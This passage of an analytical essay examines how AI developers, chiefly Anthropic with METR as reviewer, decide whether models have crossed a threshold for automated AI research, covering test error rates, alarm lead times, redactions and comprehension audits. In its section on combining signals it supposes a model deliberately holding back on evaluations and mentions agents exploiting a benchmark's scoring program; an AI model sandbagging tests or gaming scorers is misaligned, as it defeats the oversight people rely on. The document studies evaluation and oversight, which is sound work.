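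The same measurement can lead to opposite conclusions at different companies. An index that used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28 meets Anthropic's first condition for acceleration, but OpenAI's fivefold threshold would require a rise of about 70 points a year. Google DeepMind's wording gives no number, so its staff would have to decide whether a doubling is "substantial".

Anthropic's old capability threshold would probably have given more warning than its current one. In March 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company planned extra protection for a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. Such a model would probably appear well before one that could replace the whole staff. Anthropic accepts in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured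 thresholds with milder safeguards.

Anthropic also defines a doubling as two normal years of combined progress in compute and algorithms within one year. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the pace would then require the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast.

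### The cost of a wrong answer

No measurement can show with certainty whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a developer has to weigh the risk of imposing expensive safeguards on a model that doesn't need them against the risk of omitting them from one that does.

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any test, that a new model has crossed a threshold. The test raises an alarm for 90% of models that have crossed it and for 10% of models that have not. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have crossed, and 90 of those set off the alarm. Of the 900 that have not, 90 also set it off, so only half of the alarms are correct. Of the 820 models that do not set off the alarm, 10 have crossed, which is about 1%.

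If poor elicitation reduces the test's detection rate to 50%, the test misses 50 of the 100 models that have crossed the threshold. A model that triggers no alarm then has a 50/860 chance, or about 6%, of having crossed it.

| Chance before the test | Detection rate | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 36% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
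| 50% | 50% | 83% | 36% |

The prior probability that a model has crossed the threshold matters as much as the quality of the test. A low score that was reassuring about a 2024 model is much less reassuring about a model from a company whose progress has recently sped up.

Whether 6% is low enough depends on the costs. Let F be the cost of unnecessary safeguards and M the cost of a missed crossing, and assume that the safeguards would prevent the harm. Adding them is then worthwhile if the probability p satisfies

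p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards whenever the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 1/21, or 4.8%. With the better test, a negative result brings that probability down to 1.2%, and the developer can reasonably go ahead without them. With the weaker test, it is still 5.8% after a negative result, so the developer should add the safeguards whatever the result.

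Testers can also make the alarm more sensitive by lowering the pass mark. Suppose this raises detection from 90% to 99% but false alarms from 10% to 40%. If the starting probability that the threshold has been crossed is 10%, the lower mark reduces average harm only if a miss is more than 30 times as harmful as a false alarm. Nobody knows the real ratio. But most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, through a delayed product for example, while the harm from a miss would fall largely on other people. This gives the developer a reason to set the pass mark too high, even if it interprets every result honestly.

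### Warning early enough

A correct alarm is of little use if the developer then needs a year to build the safeguards. The alarm level therefore has to lie below the dangerous level by at least the progress that will happen in the meantime. If a measure doubles every d months, and testing and safeguards together take T months, then

alarm level = dangerous level / 2^(T/d)

This example again treats month-long projects (167 hours) as the dangerous level. METR's investigation at Anthropic took about 11 weeks, and another week passed before publication, so three months is a realistic estimate for a thorough assessment. The table adds either three or twelve months for the safeguards.

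| Testing and safeguards | Alarm level if the horizon doubles every four months | Alarm level if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 months | 59 hours | 21 hours |
| 3 + 12 months | 12 hours | 55 minutes |

An alarm set at 55 minutes would have gone off for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and few people would have taken it seriously. If progress can double in speed, a developer with a year of work to do has to finish most of it before the alarm goes off and leave only the last steps for afterwards.

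Some of the safeguards Anthropic plans for its threshold would be hard to finish by a set date. It wants ambitious research projects on protecting its models against the world's best-resourced attackers, and nobody can say in advance how long such research will take. It also wants complete logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Building these logs is mostly an engineering job. Anthropic also plans systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined.

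The wait between reports also uses up lead time. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If AI progress doubled in speed, a six-month gap between reports would contain a year of progress at the old pace.

A developer could gain time by delaying the use of new models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses a proposal to require a fixed lag before a developer may use a model for AI research. The lag would slow the feedback loop and give testers time to test the model before it contributes to its successor.

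An acceleration threshold has a worse problem, because a doubled pace takes about half a year to show up in an index. Anthropic's wording partly solves this by counting a doubling the company expects. A forecast can come early enough, but it leaves more room for judgement.

### Anthropic's verdict in 2026

In February, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and reported in May that it agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

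One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one. This matters because the survey covered only 16 people, so one answer is 6% of the total. Even if all 16 had agreed that the model could not do their work, up to about one in six of the wider staff could still have disagreed.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. That evidence is reasonable, but it was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model. A reviewer should judge the argument separately from the conclusion because, although Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, the same kind of argument could have led a developer to clear a more dangerous model.

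METR issued a second version of its review to cover Anthropic's planned changes to the report. Outside review therefore had some effect on the published argument, though about three months late.

In its next public report, in August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold. According to Rodriguez, it wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was correct, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty of any such estimate, so Anthropic could just as accurately have written that it could not tell whether its models had reached the threshold.

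In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a lower bound of 1.5. METR's November estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Whether that counts as a doubling depends on who has the burden of proof. The table shows the estimate at which the threshold would count as crossed under each rule, if the interval keeps the same relative width.

| Rule | Estimate needed |
|---|---|
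| Crossed unless the whole interval is below 2 | About 1.4 |
| Crossed when the best estimate reaches 2 | 2.0 |
| Crossed only when the whole interval is above 2 | About 2.5 |

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a rule for deciding when the threshold is crossed. METR's protocol for testing agents uses the most cautious rule. Under that rule, an estimate of 1.97 in August would already have counted as a crossing, unless its uncertainty interval was very narrow. Under the strictest standard of proof, Anthropic had still not crossed the threshold in November. The cautious rule seems right for a threshold that is supposed to give warning, but an estimate of 1.4, which Toby Ord considers more accurate for Anthropic, would also count as a crossing.

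The baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose the index gained 14 points a year on average but 17 points a year during its best three generations. A new pace of 27 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the best period.

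On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Four days later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the company appeared to have already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. She was therefore interpreting METR's public findings alongside Anthropic's policy, without adding new data.

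The policy's wording supports her. It requires a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, but the link to automated research only has to be plausible. METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration easily meets that standard, even if the true share is much lower. The evidence for the doubling itself is weaker, because METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3.

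Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied on the day METR published, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He did not say whether the company had crossed its threshold, but promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, its position relative to the policy, and new safety measures.

Anthropic announced its decision in an updated filing on 10 November. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by the technology site Gizmodo, says that the company now treated the threshold as reached. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic based this on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications but had not said what it would do as a result.

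The change came roughly three months after the assessment of "less than a factor of 2". Playtech notes that it may reflect a reassessment of what future models will be able to do rather than a new discovery. This is a sensible use of the word "expect", but it also means that Anthropic could probably have reached the same verdict earlier, since a company that expected its pace to keep rising from 1.97 had good reason to expect a doubling.

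Crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public targets rather than hard commitments. It also separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because a company that paused by itself might leave the lead to developers with weaker protections. At this threshold, its recommendations for the industry include a strong argument that neither state-backed groups nor employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe.

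### What outsiders could check

Anthropic redacted a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms described in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

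These terms prevented Anthropic from changing METR's verdict, but they did not let anyone else test it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even a complete set of documents would not have settled the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team, which a single published number would hide.

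McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping other developers is serious, because a list of the methods that made Anthropic's research twice as fast would be useful to every competitor. But that concern applies much more to descriptions of methods than to details such as a histogram of staff estimates or the size of an interval.

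Giving more people confidential access would reduce the need for trust without publishing a roadmap. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the material. A less confrontational option is to have a second group of reviewers analyse the same evidence before seeing METR's answer. Outsiders would have much better grounds to believe a figure near 2 if both groups reached it independently, but if one group found 1.3, they would know that the result depends on the reviewer.

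### One trigger or several signals

A single trigger is the simplest way to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The developer names a test and a score in advance, and everybody can see whether a model has passed. But it is hard to find a score that reliably shows a model can automate AI research. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey also doubted that anyone could draw an effective line for it. One argued that the more concrete a line is, the further it is from the abstract danger it is meant to represent. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of the tasks in RE-Bench but could not automate AI research.

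Combining several signals reduces dependence on any one test. If each test detects 90% of crossings and has a 10% false alarm rate, and the tests' errors are assumed to be independent, one positive result raises the probability of a crossing from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%.

| Rule for the alarm | Detection | False alarms | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
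| One test | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Either of two tests | 99% | 19% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Both of two tests | 81% | 1% | 90% | 2.1% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 3% | 79% | 0.3% |

The two-out-of-three rule's excellent results depend on the assumption that the tests are independent. Suppose instead that a model that has crossed the threshold has a 40% chance of holding back on all the tests at once. The "either of two" rule then detects 59% of crossings instead of 99%, and the probability that a model has crossed the threshold when neither test raises an alarm rises from 0.1% to 5%. Adding more tests of the same kind would barely help, because the model would hold back on those too.

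A developer should combine measurements that go wrong for different reasons. If a model underperforms on a test it recognises, the developer's own records may still show that it finishes many real tasks unaided. Experts who read agents' papers may find the work poor even when the agents scored well on a benchmark by exploiting its scoring program.

The rule for combining signals also has to match the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, either full replacement of its staff or a doubled pace is enough, so a negative result on one cannot cancel a positive result on the other. In autumn 2026, Claude could not yet do the most important research alone, but the pace had roughly doubled. Under a rule that required both signals or averaged them, the threshold would not have counted as crossed.

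Anthropic mostly relies on expert judgement. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so its framework calls for a strong argument instead. This lets it use evidence that nobody anticipated, such as interviews or a sudden change in how staff work. Zvi objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time and judges the strength of its own arguments, so the arrangement depends on trusting Anthropic. He thinks the most important parts are the regular risk reports and the points at which senior executives and the board can veto a large advance.

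His objection became more pressing as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, because a judgment that the company had crossed a safety threshold could affect the share price. The listing also gave the company a reason to be accurate, since misleading investors can have legal consequences. Anthropic's clearest statement about its threshold appeared in the filing.

Outside reviewers are a check on this kind of judgement, and the policy calls for at least one who is expert, candid and disinterested. In its May review, one such reviewer, METR, found errors in reasoning that Anthropic had missed or tolerated. In its November review, it produced an estimate that outsiders took more seriously than Anthropic's own. METR still depended on Anthropic for access and for permission to publish evidence. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case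 for safety and whether that case is good enough.

A workable procedure would use all of these methods at different stages. An investigation would start when any one of several dissimilar signals reached a level fixed in advance. Outside reviewers would then have a limited time to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. If they could not show that it was below the threshold, the developer would treat it as above. The signals that are easy to measure could then be sensitive, because a false alarm would lead to a few weeks of review and would not by itself delay a release.

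### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues object that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity, agents' success rates and human intervention, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is a partial exception, though it concerns the outcome rather than how people supervise the work. The share of research that Claude "leads" could rise from 26% to 60% without breaking any published rule.

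They also argue that none of the published figures measures whether people understand what they approve. The intervention rate comes closest, but a researcher may intervene because she found a mistake in the code, or only because the output looked wrong and she wants the agent to try again. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

Their remedy is the *comprehension audit*, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method. The people responsible must then explain it without help from AI. Together, they must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, and have a good grasp of the main findings. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

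In the study of a learning-rate schedule, an auditor might ask the researcher how the agent chose the comparison, what its code does after a crash, and why she believes the result. If she had read only the agent's summary, she would probably fail. Work on the schedule, and on any release that depends on it, would then stop until she could answer. A team that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

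Auditing a sample is enough to find a widespread problem. If people poorly understand 20% of a laboratory's contributions, ten random audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one such contribution (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the share is 5%, the chance is only 40%, and raising it to 95% would take 59 audits. Auditors could do better by concentrating on the changes that most affect the next model.

The evidence for the underlying problem is suggestive. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and they wrote far fewer per line on code from automated accounts. A review with few comments can still be good, and these projects may differ from frontier companies. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI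 understood it less well. Nobody has yet shown that comprehension audits would make a frontier model safer.

An audit cannot detect acceleration. At Anthropic, where most of the gain has come from AI assisting researchers, they might pass every audit while the pace of progress doubles again. Setting the pass mark also takes judgement, so the proposal replaces one question, how much automation is too much, with another, how well somebody has to understand the result. The second is easier because examiners have long experience of asking it.

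The main drawback is that this slows research. Suppose an agent completes a ten-day study in an hour, but a researcher needs a day to understand it well enough to pass the audit. Research of this kind can then go at most ten times as fast as before, however good the agents become. Bodkin and colleagues want this limit, but a company that accepted it alone could fall behind competitors that did not. Anthropic gives the same reason for not following its industry-wide recommendations by itself. Auditors might soon be available, because Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Bodkin and colleagues would have independent staff in that position do the audits.
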